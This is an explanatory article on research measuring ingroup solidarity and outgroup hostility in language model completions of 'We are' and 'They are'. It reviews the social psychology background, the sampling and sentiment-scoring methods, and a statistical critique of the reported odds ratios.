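# Ingroup solidarity and outgroup hostility in language model text completions

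## What do psychologists mean by favouring "us" over "them", and why test a language model for it?

Social psychologists use "ingroup solidarity" to mean people's tendency to think well of the groups they count as "us" (the ingroup), and "outgroup hostility" to mean their tendency to distrust or dislike the groups they count as "them" (the outgroup). Researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by predicting what comes next. A version of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level". OPT-IML-30B, a model from Meta, continued "They are" with "just a bunch of dumb f**ks".

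Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text, and some with further training, wrote positive sentences more often after "We are" and negative ones more often after "They are", with the odds roughly doubling in each case. Some kinds of further training reduced the difference.

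The two completions are vivid but not typical. In the same table, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B continues "They are" with praise that ends in "the true friends of all people". BLOOM-1.1B continues "We are" with what reads like an apology to a customer, which the program that scored the sentences counted as negative. The finding is about proportions across 2,000 sentences per model, so no single sentence can demonstrate it.

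### Social identity and the minimal group experiments

The expectation that "we" would attract praise comes from social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. They define social identity as the part of people's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel they belong to. They assume that people want to think well of themselves, that a group's good or bad reputation carries over to its members, and that people judge their own group by comparing it with others. People therefore have a reason to see their group as better than a relevant rival, even when the two have nothing to fight over.

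That last clause was new, because the established account traced hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest. The best-known evidence for that account came from Muzafer Sherif, who divided boys at holiday camps into groups and had them compete in contests that only one side could win. Friendships from before the split did not survive it. Tajfel wanted to know whether the conflict was necessary.

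In 1971 Tajfel, Billig and colleagues therefore created groups based on almost nothing. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each participant privately that he was, say, an "overestimator" or a member of the Klee group. They assigned these labels at random, though the labels seemed to be based on the answers. No participant knew who else was in his group.

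Each boy then worked alone through a booklet of payoff tables, dividing money between two other participants whom he knew only by code number and group. He never allotted anything to himself, so favouring his group could not make him richer. The tables separated motives that usually lead to the same choice. Suppose one option gives 19 points to a member of the boy's own group and 25 to a member of the other group, a second gives 13 to each, and a third gives 7 and 1. The first option gives the ingroup member the most points and has the highest total, the second is fair, and the third gives the ingroup member the fewest points but the largest lead over the outgroup member.

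The boys favoured their own group, though fairness also influenced their choices. Tajfel and Turner report that when the boys showed favouritism, they cared more about how far ahead their group was than about how much it received. They gave up money for their own side to stay ahead. They were also less generous when both recipients came from the outgroup than when both came from the ingroup, although being generous to the outgroup would have cost the ingroup nothing. Billig and Tajfel obtained the same results in 1973 after telling participants that the assignment was random, which makes it hard to argue that the boys were simply rewarding people with similar tastes.

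One objection is that the boys did what they thought the experimenters wanted, since they could have taken being assigned to a group and then given money to divide between groups as a hint. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority of participants guessed the hypothesis, and that this minority did not always act on it. They add that the hint could as easily have prompted an equal split, or a joint effort to get as much money as possible from the experimenters, so it does not explain why participants competed so readily. This is a good reply, but the participants may still have been following a rule about how groups behave that they had picked up from their culture. A language model learns only from text, so a rule of that sort is the more natural thing to look for in one.

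Later work has mostly upheld the effect. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that the older samples were mostly white, middle-class students from richer countries. But they also cite a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found ingroup favouritism, in varying strength, in all 20 countries it covered. The number of groups may matter too. *The minimal group paradigm*, a preliminary study of categorization into two versus three groups, links an absence of discrimination to a third group, which blurs the contrast between "us" and "them".

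### Liking "us" without disliking "them"

Discrimination of this kind need not involve hatred. In *The Psychology of Prejudice*, Brewer (1999) uses cross-cultural research and laboratory experiments to argue that, contrary to a common assumption, identification with an ingroup is independent of negative attitudes toward outgroups, and that much discrimination consists of special treatment for insiders. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, take a possible mechanism from her earlier work, in which a group boundary brings fellow members closer to the self but leaves outsiders at roughly the same distance.

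Brewer claims that attachment to an ingroup can exist without hostility to outsiders, but she did not think this attachment harmless. In a line from the 1999 article that Macmillan reprints in a textbook, she writes that the factors behind it "also provide a fertile ground for antagonism and distrust" of outsiders.

If people rate "us" above "them", the gap alone doesn't show whether they have raised their rating of "us" or lowered their rating of "them". Separating the two requires a neutral point of comparison. Whether the prompts "We are" and "They are" can provide one depends on how the test is designed.

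### What the pronouns do on their own

*Us and Them* (Perdue, Dovidio and colleagues, 1990) reports three experiments on American undergraduates. It is the closest forerunner of the sentence-completion test because it relies only on pronouns, without naming or creating any groups.

In the first experiment 23 students saw 108 pairs, each a real word and a nonsense syllable, and pressed a key to show which was the word. They thought it was a test of verbal skill. For half the students, the syllable "xeh" always appeared beside "us", "we" or "ours", and "yof" always beside "them", "they" or "theirs"; for the other half, the experimenters swapped the two syllables in case one sounded nicer. Four other syllables appeared with pronouns such as "he", "she", "me" and "you", and served as controls. Afterwards the students, none of whom had noticed the pairing, rated all six syllables for pleasantness.

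The second experiment measured how quickly 30 students decided whether a trait such as "helpful" or "sloppy" was good or bad. Before each trait appeared, a pronoun flashed up for 55 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice it. The third experiment used "we", "they" and a meaningless "xxx" as the hidden flash, and asked 32 students whether a word such as "kind" or "cruel" could ever describe a person.

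| Measure | "Us" words | "Them" words | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: pleasantness of the paired syllable (standardized) | 0.68 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Experiment 2: time to judge positive traits | 1,020 ms | 1,108 ms | none |
| Experiment 2: time to judge negative traits | 1,174 ms | 1,070 ms | none |
| Experiment 3: time to judge positive traits | 747 ms | 810 ms | 804 ms |
| Experiment 3: time to judge negative traits | 935 ms | 862 ms | 861 ms |

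Perdue and colleagues concluded, in line with Brewer, that the bias came mainly from a more positive response to the ingroup. The second experiment alone doesn't show this, because "us" words sped up responses to good traits and "them" words sped up responses to bad ones. But the third experiment included a control, "xxx", and students responded almost exactly the same way after "they" as after "xxx". "We" sped up responses to good traits and somewhat slowed responses to bad ones. Pairing syllables with "us" words also raised their ratings well above the controls, while the drop for "them" words was not statistically significant.

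The researchers themselves raise a rival explanation. "We" includes "I", and most people think well of themselves, so the warmth may be towards the self rather than the group. They counter that syllables paired with "me" and "mine" scored only 0.29, below the 0.68 for the "us" words. If self-regard were the whole cause, "me" should have scored at least as high. But the difference between the two scores was not significant, and a study with 23 participants could hardly settle the question. A meaningless letter string is also an imperfect baseline, because it may put less load on memory than a real word.

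Group feeling affects not only pronouns but also how abstractly people describe behaviour. In 1989 Anne Maass and colleagues named this the linguistic intergroup bias. People describe an outgroup member's bad behaviour in more abstract terms than an ingroup member's, and do the reverse with good behaviour. Saying "he is violent" instead of "he pushed someone" turns an event into a character trait and leads the listener to expect more of the same. In the preprint of their study, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) present their work as building on laboratory research into this bias, although their test measures how positive or negative a sentence is, not how abstract it is.

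### How a program could pick up the pattern

Perdue and colleagues also suggested that pronouns might acquire their emotional associations through the same conditioning that worked on "xeh" in the laboratory, with a word that often appears near pleasant words becoming pleasant itself. They could not show that this happens as people learn a language, but language models are trained in a similar way.

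During training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty over an enormous body of text. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Hu and colleagues found that in four large collections of web text, "We are" is followed by something positive more often than "They are" is. A model that predicts those collections well will have learned this difference and will reproduce it when it writes.

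Through this process, the model could reproduce the favouritism in its training text without belonging to a group or caring about its self-esteem. On this reading, social identity theory explains the motives of the people who wrote the text.

In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues showed that word embeddings, a simpler technology than language models, reproduced human-like social biases when computed from a large web corpus. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. These patterns of co-occurrence were enough to produce the biases without anyone adding them on purpose. Language models, unlike embeddings, turn such associations into sentences that people read.

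Hu and colleagues test language models for this bias partly because writing assistants built on such models have swayed users' views in earlier research. They worry about a loop in which models learn a bias from people and pass it back to them. Earlier studies had mostly looked at prejudice against particular groups, by gender, ethnicity or religion, and researchers had to put together a new set of test questions for each group, which was laborious. A test built on "we" and "they" doesn't require a list of groups and works on any model that can finish a sentence.

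### Three kinds of training

The choice of model matters a great deal. A base model, such as GPT-3 or the original Llama 2, has had only the training just described, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It can continue "They are" without any explanation of the task, but it is hard to hold a conversation with because it treats a question as text to continue and may not answer it.

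Instruction tuning trains a model further on pairs of requests and good answers so that it follows instructions. Preference tuning trains it further on judgments of which of several answers is better. Developers can do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers like those people preferred, or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the comparisons. Virtually every commercial chatbot has had further training, typically of both kinds. A base model's completions of "They are" therefore reflect what it learned from web text, but they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT will write for a customer.

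## How is the "We are" and "They are" test run and scored?

Hu and colleagues collected at least 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each model. They used a second program to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, then compared the two sets with a regression.

### Generating and filtering the sentences

A base model receives only the stem "We are" or "They are", which Hu and colleagues call the default prompt. The software then adds up to 50 tokens, drawing each one at random according to the model's probabilities. If it always took the most likely token, it would produce the same sentence every time from a given stem. Holtzman and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that searching for the most probable text also tends to produce bland sentences and repetitive loops.

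Drawing from the whole vocabulary has a different drawback, because thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a tiny probability, together come up often enough to spoil a sentence. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen value *p*. The software sets the probability of every token outside the nucleus to zero and scales up the probabilities inside it so that they add up to 1.

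Hu and colleagues set *p* to 0.95. Suppose that after "We are" a model gives "a" a probability of 0.40, "the" 0.30, "not" 0.20 and "proud" 0.07, with 0.03 spread over everything else. The first three total only 0.90, so the software also includes "proud", which brings the total to 0.97. It then draws from those four words alone.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Hu and colleagues set it to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, unless the model's developers recommended other settings. Small differences between two models may therefore come from their settings, but each model had the same settings for "We are" and "They are".

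Many of the sentences were useless or nearly identical, so the researchers dropped any that had fewer than ten characters or five words, or that repeated five consecutive words from another sentence. They kept generating until at least 1,000 distinct sentences remained for each stem. They generally discarded 40 to 70% of the raw output.

This filter removed more "we" sentences than "they" sentences. In the supplement to their preprint, Hu and colleagues report that under the default prompt, most models kept 30 to 40% of their "we" sentences and 40 to 50% of their "they" sentences. For Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct, a model from AI21, the figures were 8% and 41%. The final 1,000 sentences therefore represent the variety of things a model writes after a stem, not how often it writes each one. If the repeated "we" sentences are mostly cheerful slogans, removing them makes the measured gap smaller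 than in the raw output.

### Getting a chatbot to finish a sentence

The default prompt often doesn't work on chat models, because they treat "We are" as a message the user sent before finishing it. A typical GPT-4 reply contains an apology that the message seems to have "got cut off" and a request for the rest.

Hu and colleagues next tried asking directly, "Can you help me finish a sentence? The sentence is: we are". This produced sentences, but the same few recurred. Of the ten random examples in the supplement, two are "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way", and two more replace "tackle" with "face" or "take on". Another two begin "We are here to assist you with any questions". The five-word rule would keep only one of the four sentences about challenges, so collecting 1,000 distinct sentences this way would be impractical. Raising the temperature did not solve this.

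The solution was to give the model something to write about. The instruction prompt starts with the word "Context" and a random sentence from C4, a large collection of web text, then asks for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". A context about a bakery might lead to a sentence about bread, and the next context to one about a different topic. With this prompt, 62% of GPT-4's "we" sentences and 84% of its "they" sentences were kept.

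Hu and colleagues argue that the contexts introduce no bias overall because they are random. That is right for the comparison between stems, since gloomy and cheerful contexts should appear about equally often before "we" and "they". But chat models are harder to compare with base models, because completing a sentence after reading a context is a different task from completing one after seeing only two words.

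### Labelling the sentences

The program that labels the sentences is also a language model, but a small one used to classify text rather than write it. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, started with RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, and trained it further on about 124 million tweets. Its developers then trained it to recognize sentiment, using a collection that Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020), in *TweetEval*, assembled from earlier competitions. The collection has 45,389 training tweets, each labeled positive, neutral or negative.

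The classifier gives each sentence a score for each of three labels, and the scores add up to 1. It then assigns the label with the highest score, according to *ChatGPT in education* (2023), a study of tweets that used the same classifier. In the main study, the assigned label's score averaged 0.78 but went as low as 0.34, almost a three-way tie. The regressions give a label the same weight whether its score was 0.34 or 0.99.

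Hu and colleagues say they chose this classifier partly because their sentences are about as long as social media posts. The generated sentences average about 17 tokens, and the sentiment tweets average about 19, according to Barbieri and colleagues. The style may match less well, since a model trained on web pages also writes like a company brochure or a news report.

The classifier makes many mistakes even on tweets. Loureiro and colleagues report a score of 73.7 on the sentiment test. They calculate the percentage of positive tweets that the classifier labels correctly, do the same for neutral and negative tweets, and average the three. Random guessing would score about 33.

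Classifier mistakes that affect both stems equally would usually make the asymmetry look smaller than it is. A classifier that treated the word "we" itself as positive would be a more serious problem, because it could create a gap where none exists. Hu and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten other methods, partly so that their results would not depend on one program's quirks.

### The two regressions

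For each model the researchers fitted two logistic regressions, a standard method for outcomes with only two values. The first asks whether a sentence is positive, and counts neutral and negative sentences together as "not positive". With the odds written out on the left, its equation is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁ · Ingroup + β₂ · TTR + β₃ · Length

- *p* is the probability that the classifier labels the sentence positive, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a positive label.
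- Ingroup is 1 if the sentence starts with "We are" and 0 if it starts with "They are".
- TTR is the type-to-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- Length is the number of tokens in the sentence, on a rescaled range.
- α sets the starting level, and each β measures how much its variable changes the log of the odds.

When Ingroup goes from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes, the left side rises by β₁, which multiplies the odds of a positive sentence by *e* to the power β₁. Hu and colleagues report this multiplier, an odds ratio, as ingroup solidarity. A value above 1 means that "we" sentences have higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences.

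The second regression has the same form but predicts a negative label, with neutral grouped with positive. It replaces Ingroup with Outgroup, which is 1 for "They are" and 0 for "We are". The odds ratio for Outgroup measures outgroup hostility, and a value above 1 means that "they" sentences have higher odds of being negative than "we" sentences. Because neutral sentences are grouped with negative ones in the first regression and positive ones in the second, a model can show one effect without the other.

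The regressions include sentence length and lexical diversity as rough indicators of how well the model was writing. A longer sentence has more room for emotional words, and a model stuck in a loop may repeat the same one. The sentence about "the true friends of all people" has 13 different words out of 23, a lexical diversity of 0.565. The GPT-2 sentence about talented young people has 15 out of 16, or 0.9375. Without these controls, a difference in length or repetition between the stems could look like a difference in attitude.

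The controls can matter very little. The smallest GPT-2 generated 482 positive sentences out of 1,000 after "We are" and 271 after "They are". The odds of a positive sentence are 482/518 (0.93) and 271/729 (0.37), so the odds ratio is 2.50 without controls. The regression, which includes the controls, gives 2.53. For negative sentences, the ratio is 2.35 without controls and 2.34 with them.

### The threshold for a significant result

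Hu and colleagues ran the default prompt on 56 models and fit two regressions per model, for a total of 112 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance would produce five or six "significant" results if no model had any asymmetry. They therefore divided 0.05 by 112 and counted a result as significant only if its *P* value was below 0.0004. This keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests at about 5%.

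A strict threshold also misses some real effects. BLOOM-560M has a hostility ratio of 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.10. This result would easily pass an ordinary significance test but fails the stricter one used here. The study therefore lists the model among six that show no outgroup hostility, though "no significant hostility" would be a fairer description.

For an overall figure, the researchers pooled all 112,000 sentences in a mixed-effects regression, which gives each model its own starting level but estimates one odds ratio for all of them. The odds ratio was 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. The confidence intervals are narrow (1.89 to 1.98 for solidarity) because there are so many sentences. They indicate little about how much the models differ, and individual models' solidarity ratios range from 0.94 to 2.64.

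### What "93% more likely" means

Hu and colleagues write that, in the pooled results, a "we" sentence was "93% more likely to be positive" and a "they" sentence "115% more likely to be negative". These figures are increases in *odds*, which are larger than the corresponding increases in the percentage of sentences. Most readers would wrongly take them to mean nearly twice as many positive sentences and more than twice as many negative ones.

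If 30% of a model's "they" sentences are positive, the odds of a positive sentence are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of 0.83 for the "we" sentences. A share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so about 45% (0.83/1.83) of the "we" sentences are positive. That is 1.5 times the share for "they" sentences, not 1.93 times.

For hostility, suppose 20% of the "we" sentences are negative, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.15 gives odds of 0.54, so about 35% of the "they" sentences are negative, or 1.75 times the "we" percentage. The starting percentages here and in the table are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

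| Invented starting share | Odds ratio | Share for the other stem | Times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of "they" sentences positive | 1.93 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 30% of "they" sentences positive | 1.93 | 45% | 1.5 |
| 60% of "they" sentences positive | 1.93 | 74% | 1.2 |
| 5% of "we" sentences negative | 2.15 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 20% of "we" sentences negative | 2.15 | 35% | 1.75 |

The real shares are fairly close to the invented ones. Totals in the preprint's supplement imply that, across the 56 models, about 48% of "we" sentences and 32% of "they" sentences were positive, while 12% of "we" sentences and 22% of "they" sentences were negative. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the difference in a figure caption in the same preprint, where they call "we" sentences "about twice more likely to be positive", when they were about one and a half times as likely.

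An odds ratio also doesn't show how much negative text a model writes. Gemma-7B-IT, a chat model from Google, has a hostility ratio of 8.66, one of the highest in the study, but it wrote only 16 negative sentences out of 1,000 after "We are" and 127 after "They are". OPT-IML-30B has a ratio of only 2.57, but it wrote 383 negative "they" sentences, three times as many as Gemma. Its ratio is lower because it also wrote 197 negative "we" sentences.

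## What do base models write, and how does it compare with human writing?

Base models generally write more warmly after "We are" than after "They are". Hu and colleagues gave the default prompt to 56 models, 43 of them base models and 13 with some further training. All 43 base models had odds ratios above 1 for both ingroup solidarity and outgroup hostility. Across all 56 models, the pooled ratios were 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility.

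A typical base model writes more positive than negative sentences even after "They are", about 32% against 23% by the counts in the supplement to Hu and colleagues' preprint. The name "outgroup hostility" can obscure this. Meta's OPT models are the clearest exception, since all eight wrote more negative than positive sentences after "They are". OPT-6.7B wrote 367 negative and 240 positive sentences out of 1,000.

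### The models without a significant effect

Four of the 56 models showed no significant ingroup solidarity: Gemma-7B-IT (an odds ratio of 0.94), Google's text-bison (0.96), BLOOMZ-560M (1.02) and Cerebras-GPT-111M (1.30). Six showed no significant outgroup hostility: text-bison (1.03), all four BLOOMZ models (1.13 to 1.42) and BLOOM-560M (1.58). BLOOMZ is the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

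Only two of the exceptions, BLOOM-560M and Cerebras-GPT-111M, are base models, and both missed only the study's strict threshold. The others had further training, so they are evidence about tuning and don't count against the pattern in base models.

### Why LLaMA and Gemma have such high hostility ratios

Hu and colleagues plot nine models separately because their hostility ratios are so far above the rest. These are Meta's four LLaMA and three Llama 2 models, and Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. Their ratios run from 3.11 to 8.66, while most of the other models fall between 1.5 and 3. The nine models wrote fewer negative sentences about "them" than the average model did, but their ratios are high because they wrote very few negative sentences after "We are".

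| Model | Negative "we" sentences per 1,000 | Negative "they" sentences per 1,000 | Hostility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 192 | 367 | 2.42 |
| GPT-2-124M | 139 | 275 | 2.34 |
| Llama 2-70B | 36 | 146 | 4.67 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 141 | 7.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 147 | 8.42 |

Measured in percentage points, the nine outliers are close to the average for all 56 models. Their share of negative sentences is 8 to 13 points higher after "They are" than after "We are", and the average gap is about 10 points.

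The ratios are also unstable because the models wrote so few negative "we" sentences. If LLaMA-13B had written 30 of them instead of 20, its ratio without controls would have been 5.3 instead of 8.0. The 95% confidence interval around its reported ratio is 4.88 to 12.80. The ratios don't support ranking these models by hostility, or calling Gemma-7B three or four times as hostile as GPT-2.

### The human baseline

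To compare the models with people, Hu and colleagues needed human sentences with the same two openings. In the preprint they write that the ideal source would have been a representative sample of people writing sentences by hand, which they judged impractical. They turned instead to four collections of web text that developers commonly use to train language models:

- C4, the collection that also supplied the contexts for the instruction prompt.
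- OpenWebText, an open copy of the text used to train GPT-2.
- OLM, a collection of web pages from November and December 2022.
- The Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from varied sources.

The researchers used collections from slightly different periods in case the asymmetry on the web had changed over time. They picked out sentences starting with "We are" and "They are", and filtered and scored them the same way as the models' sentences. They then randomly sampled 2,000 sentences per stem from each collection, or 16,000 in all.

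| Collection | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.65 | 2.21 |
| OpenWebText | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| OLM | 1.36 | 1.80 |
| The Pile | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| All four pooled | 1.68 | 1.70 |

All eight separate ratios are statistically significant, so the asymmetry existed in human writing before any model learned from it. Its size varies a good deal between collections. The Pile has the strongest solidarity and the weakest hostility, while C4 and OLM have weaker solidarity and stronger hostility. The confidence intervals for solidarity in The Pile (1.71 to 2.27) and OLM (1.20 to 1.55) don't overlap. A different four collections could therefore have produced a noticeably different "human average."

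It is also an average over web pages rather than people. The pages include Wikipedia articles, news stories and Reddit threads, and people who post every day contribute far more sentences than those who don't.

Human and model sentences can also differ in how much text comes before them. A "We are" sentence on a web page may follow text that establishes who "we" are and what has happened to them, while a model with the default prompt is given only those two words. If web pages that *open* with "We are" tend to be companies introducing themselves, a model could write more cheerful "we" sentences than the corpus average and still predict its training text accurately. Hu and colleagues don't compare opening sentences with later ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

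### Do the models match human writing or exceed it?

Hu and colleagues compared each of the 56 models with the human sentences, using a regression on both sets with a term for whether the gap between "we" and "they" differed between model and human text. On solidarity, 44 models showed no significant difference from the human average, and on hostility, 42 showed none. The researchers conclude that most models are biased "to a similar degree" as the text they were trained on.

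However, the test could miss large differences because it used only 2,000 sentences per model and, judging by the results, a very strict threshold, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a model matches human text. Pythia-1B, a small research model, has a solidarity ratio of 2.40, which is not significantly different from the human ratio of 1.68. Text-bison has a hostility ratio of 1.03, which is almost no asymmetry, and it is also not significantly different from human text. All six models without significant hostility are among the 42.

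The line between a significant and a nonsignificant difference from human text can be almost arbitrary. OLMo-7B, with a hostility ratio of 3.01, differs significantly, and Mistral-7B, with a ratio of 3.00, does not. To show that a model matches human writing, the researchers would have had to set in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

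The direction of the differences is more informative. The supplement lists 14 models that differ significantly from human text on hostility, and all 14 are above it:

- Meta: LLaMA-13B, the two larger LLaMA models, all three Llama 2 models and OPT-IML-30B.
- Google: Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-IT.
- Other developers: Mixtral-8x7B, OLMo-7B, BLOOM-1.7B, Pythia-70M and Dolly2.0-3B.

On solidarity 12 models differ, nine of them above the human ratio. The three below it (text-bison, BLOOMZ-560M and Gemma-7B-IT) all had further training.

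The models that don't differ significantly from human writing also tend to have higher ratios. Of the 43 base models, 38 have a solidarity ratio above the human 1.68, and 41 have a hostility ratio above the human 1.70. If base models matched the human average, about half should fall on each side of it. Models in the same family share much of their training, so the 43 results aren't independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for such an uneven split.

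In the supplement, Hu and colleagues report a difference in the same direction when all 128,000 model and human sentences are pooled in one regression. The human ratio was 0.87 times the models' ratio for solidarity and 0.79 times for hostility, and both differences were significant. Models and web text therefore both show a clear asymmetry of roughly the same order, but it is somewhat larger in the models on average.

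In the same regression, the models' odds of writing a positive sentence were about 1.2 times the human odds after "They are" and about 1.4 times after "We are". The larger increase after "We are" accounts for the models' extra solidarity. The differences were smaller for negative sentences, where the models' odds were about 10% higher than the human odds after "They are" and about 12% lower after "We are".

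GPT-2 allows the closest comparison between a model and its training text, because OpenWebText imitates the collection GPT-2 learned from. All four sizes of GPT-2 have higher solidarity ratios than OpenWebText (2.16 to 2.53, against 1.92) and higher hostility ratios (1.80 to 2.45, against 1.66). Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences are only suggestive. Nucleus sampling, the method used to choose words, may contribute to them, because it drops the least likely continuations and could make common ones more common.

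### Larger models are hardly different

Larger language models usually perform better at many tasks, so Hu and colleagues checked whether they also show a stronger asymmetry. They ran a regression on 52 models from 13 families, where a family is a set of models one developer released in several sizes. Solidarity did not increase with size, and hostility increased very slightly. One step up on the rescaled measure of size multiplied the hostility ratio by 1.08, so a ratio of 2.15 would become 2.32.

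Even this small increase may have little to do with size. The regression accounted for differences between families in how positive or negative their sentences were overall, but not in the gap between "we" and "they". LLaMA and Llama 2 have unusually high hostility ratios at every size and include some of the largest models, so a difference between families could appear as an effect of size. Comparing the smallest and largest base model within each family avoids this problem.

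| Family | Smallest and largest model | Solidarity, smallest → largest | Hostility, smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 1.5B | 2.53 → 2.20 | 2.34 → 1.80 |
| OPT | 125M, 66B | 1.92 → 1.86 | 2.31 → 2.01 |
| Pythia | 70M, 12B | 2.03 → 1.97 | 2.85 → 2.17 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 111M, 13B | 1.30 → 1.98 | 2.56 → 2.40 |
| BLOOM | 560M, 3B | 1.60 → 1.82 | 1.58 → 2.08 |
| LLaMA | 7B, 65B | 1.94 → 2.14 | 3.11 → 6.00 |
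| Llama 2 | 7B, 70B | 2.22 → 2.12 | 3.87 → 4.67 |

M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The largest model shows less hostility than the smallest in four of the seven families, and more in the other three. OPT-66B has more than 500 times as many parameters as OPT-125M, yet their solidarity ratios are nearly the same. The models in between don't show a steady trend either. The Cerebras-GPT family has both the lowest solidarity ratio of any base model (1.30, at 111M) and the highest (2.64, at 590M).

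The oldest of these models, GPT-2, dates from 2019, and the newest, including Gemma and OLMo, from 2024. The ratios describe models from that period, and the size analysis doesn't support extending them to later ones. Researchers have since studied newer models. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) covers Llama-3 8B as well as GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B, and Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) examine the same question in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*.

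## Do the completions show group bias, or only how "we" and "they" are used?

The odds ratios show that models write more positively after "We are" than after "They are", but not why. Hu and colleagues treat the difference as a social identity bias. However, people also use the two phrases for different purposes, and a model could reproduce that difference in usage without having learned anything about groups.

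### Do "we" and "they" sentences have different subjects?

Companies, clubs and charities use "We are" to introduce themselves on their websites, where they have good reason to sound positive. "They are" has no comparable use. "They" can also refer to things, as in the invented shoe review "They are uncomfortable and fell apart in a week", whereas "we" always includes the speaker. The default prompt puts nothing before the stem, so "they" could refer to neighbours, enemies or objects.

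A difference in subject matter alone can make "we" sentences positive more often than "they" sentences. Suppose a model writes only about business and crime, and that 60% of its business sentences and 10% of its crime sentences are positive, whichever stem they start with. If 80% of the "we" sentences and 40% of the "they" sentences are about business, then 50% of the "we" sentences and 30% of the "they" sentences are positive. The odds ratio is 2.33, even though the pronoun makes no difference within either topic.

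Hu and colleagues tested for this in the supplement to their preprint, using sentences from 51 of the models. They fitted a structural topic model, a statistical method that finds sets of words that often occur together and estimates which sets each text draws on. They had to choose the number of topics, so they tried 20, 40, 60 and 80, and settled on 60 because it best predicted text held back from the fitting. They also tried BERTopic, which groups texts by their embeddings, but it did poorly, probably because the sentences are short. BERTopic could also have brought the embeddings' own social biases into the control.

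The topics did differ between the two stems, so the researchers added each sentence's topic to both regressions. This in effect compares "we" and "they" sentences on the same topic. After this adjustment, 44 of the 51 models still showed solidarity (average odds ratio around 2), and 37 still showed hostility (average odds ratio about 2.34).

These averages cover only the models that kept a significant effect. The supplement gives figures with and without the topic control for 50 models (the smallest GPT-2 is missing from one set). The average over all 50 is less reassuring for hostility.

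| Across 50 models | Without topic control | With topic control |
|---|---|---|
| Average solidarity ratio | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| Models with significant solidarity | 47 | 44 |
| Average hostility ratio | 2.44 | 2.08 |
| Models with significant hostility | 44 | 37 |

Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the effects remain "largely the same" holds for solidarity, where the ratio rose in 23 models and fell in 27, but the hostility ratio fell in 39 of the 50. It fell from 7.90 to 5.23 in LLaMA-13B and from 3.87 to 2.36 in Llama 2-7B. The LLaMA and Llama 2 models, whose ratios are unstable, account for much of the drop in the average hostility ratio, but without them the average still falls from 1.97 to 1.78. Some of what Hu and colleagues call outgroup hostility therefore comes from models writing about grimmer subjects after "They are".

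The topic control can't remove every difference in how "we" and "they" are used. A company's description of itself and a customer's complaint about that company may both fall under the same business topic, so the control would treat them as comparable. The control also doesn't establish whether "they" refers to people. The topic model will also put some sentences under the wrong topic, because a sentence of about 17 tokens gives it little information. To resolve part of this, readers could mark what each "they" refers to, and the researchers could then repeat the regression on the sentences about people.

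The control may also remove too much. If a model writes about crime after "They are" and about teamwork after "We are", its choice of subject is arguably part of the bias. A topic can even consist largely of insults, in which case controlling for it would hide the sentences the study is meant to find. The lower hostility ratios measure how the model writes once the subject is fixed, so they are not simply corrected versions of the original ratios.

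### Could the sentiment classifier be creating the gap?

The classifier learned from tweets, where "we" may tend to appear in happier messages than "they", so it could score "we" itself as mildly positive. Hu and colleagues also tried ten other scoring methods, including other machine-learning classifiers and dictionaries such as VADER, which combines ratings of emotional words using a set of rules. They report "broad agreement" with the main results.

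The dictionaries address this worry better. They are cruder than a trained classifier, but there is no reason for a list of emotional words to include "we" or "they", so the pronoun can't affect the score directly.

The methods disagree considerably about how many sentences are positive or negative. The preprint's supplement gives these shares for all 112,000 sentences, with both stems together:

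| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (the main classifier) | 40% | 17% |
| VADER | 49% | 14% |
| LIWC (a dictionary of word categories) | 44% | 10% |

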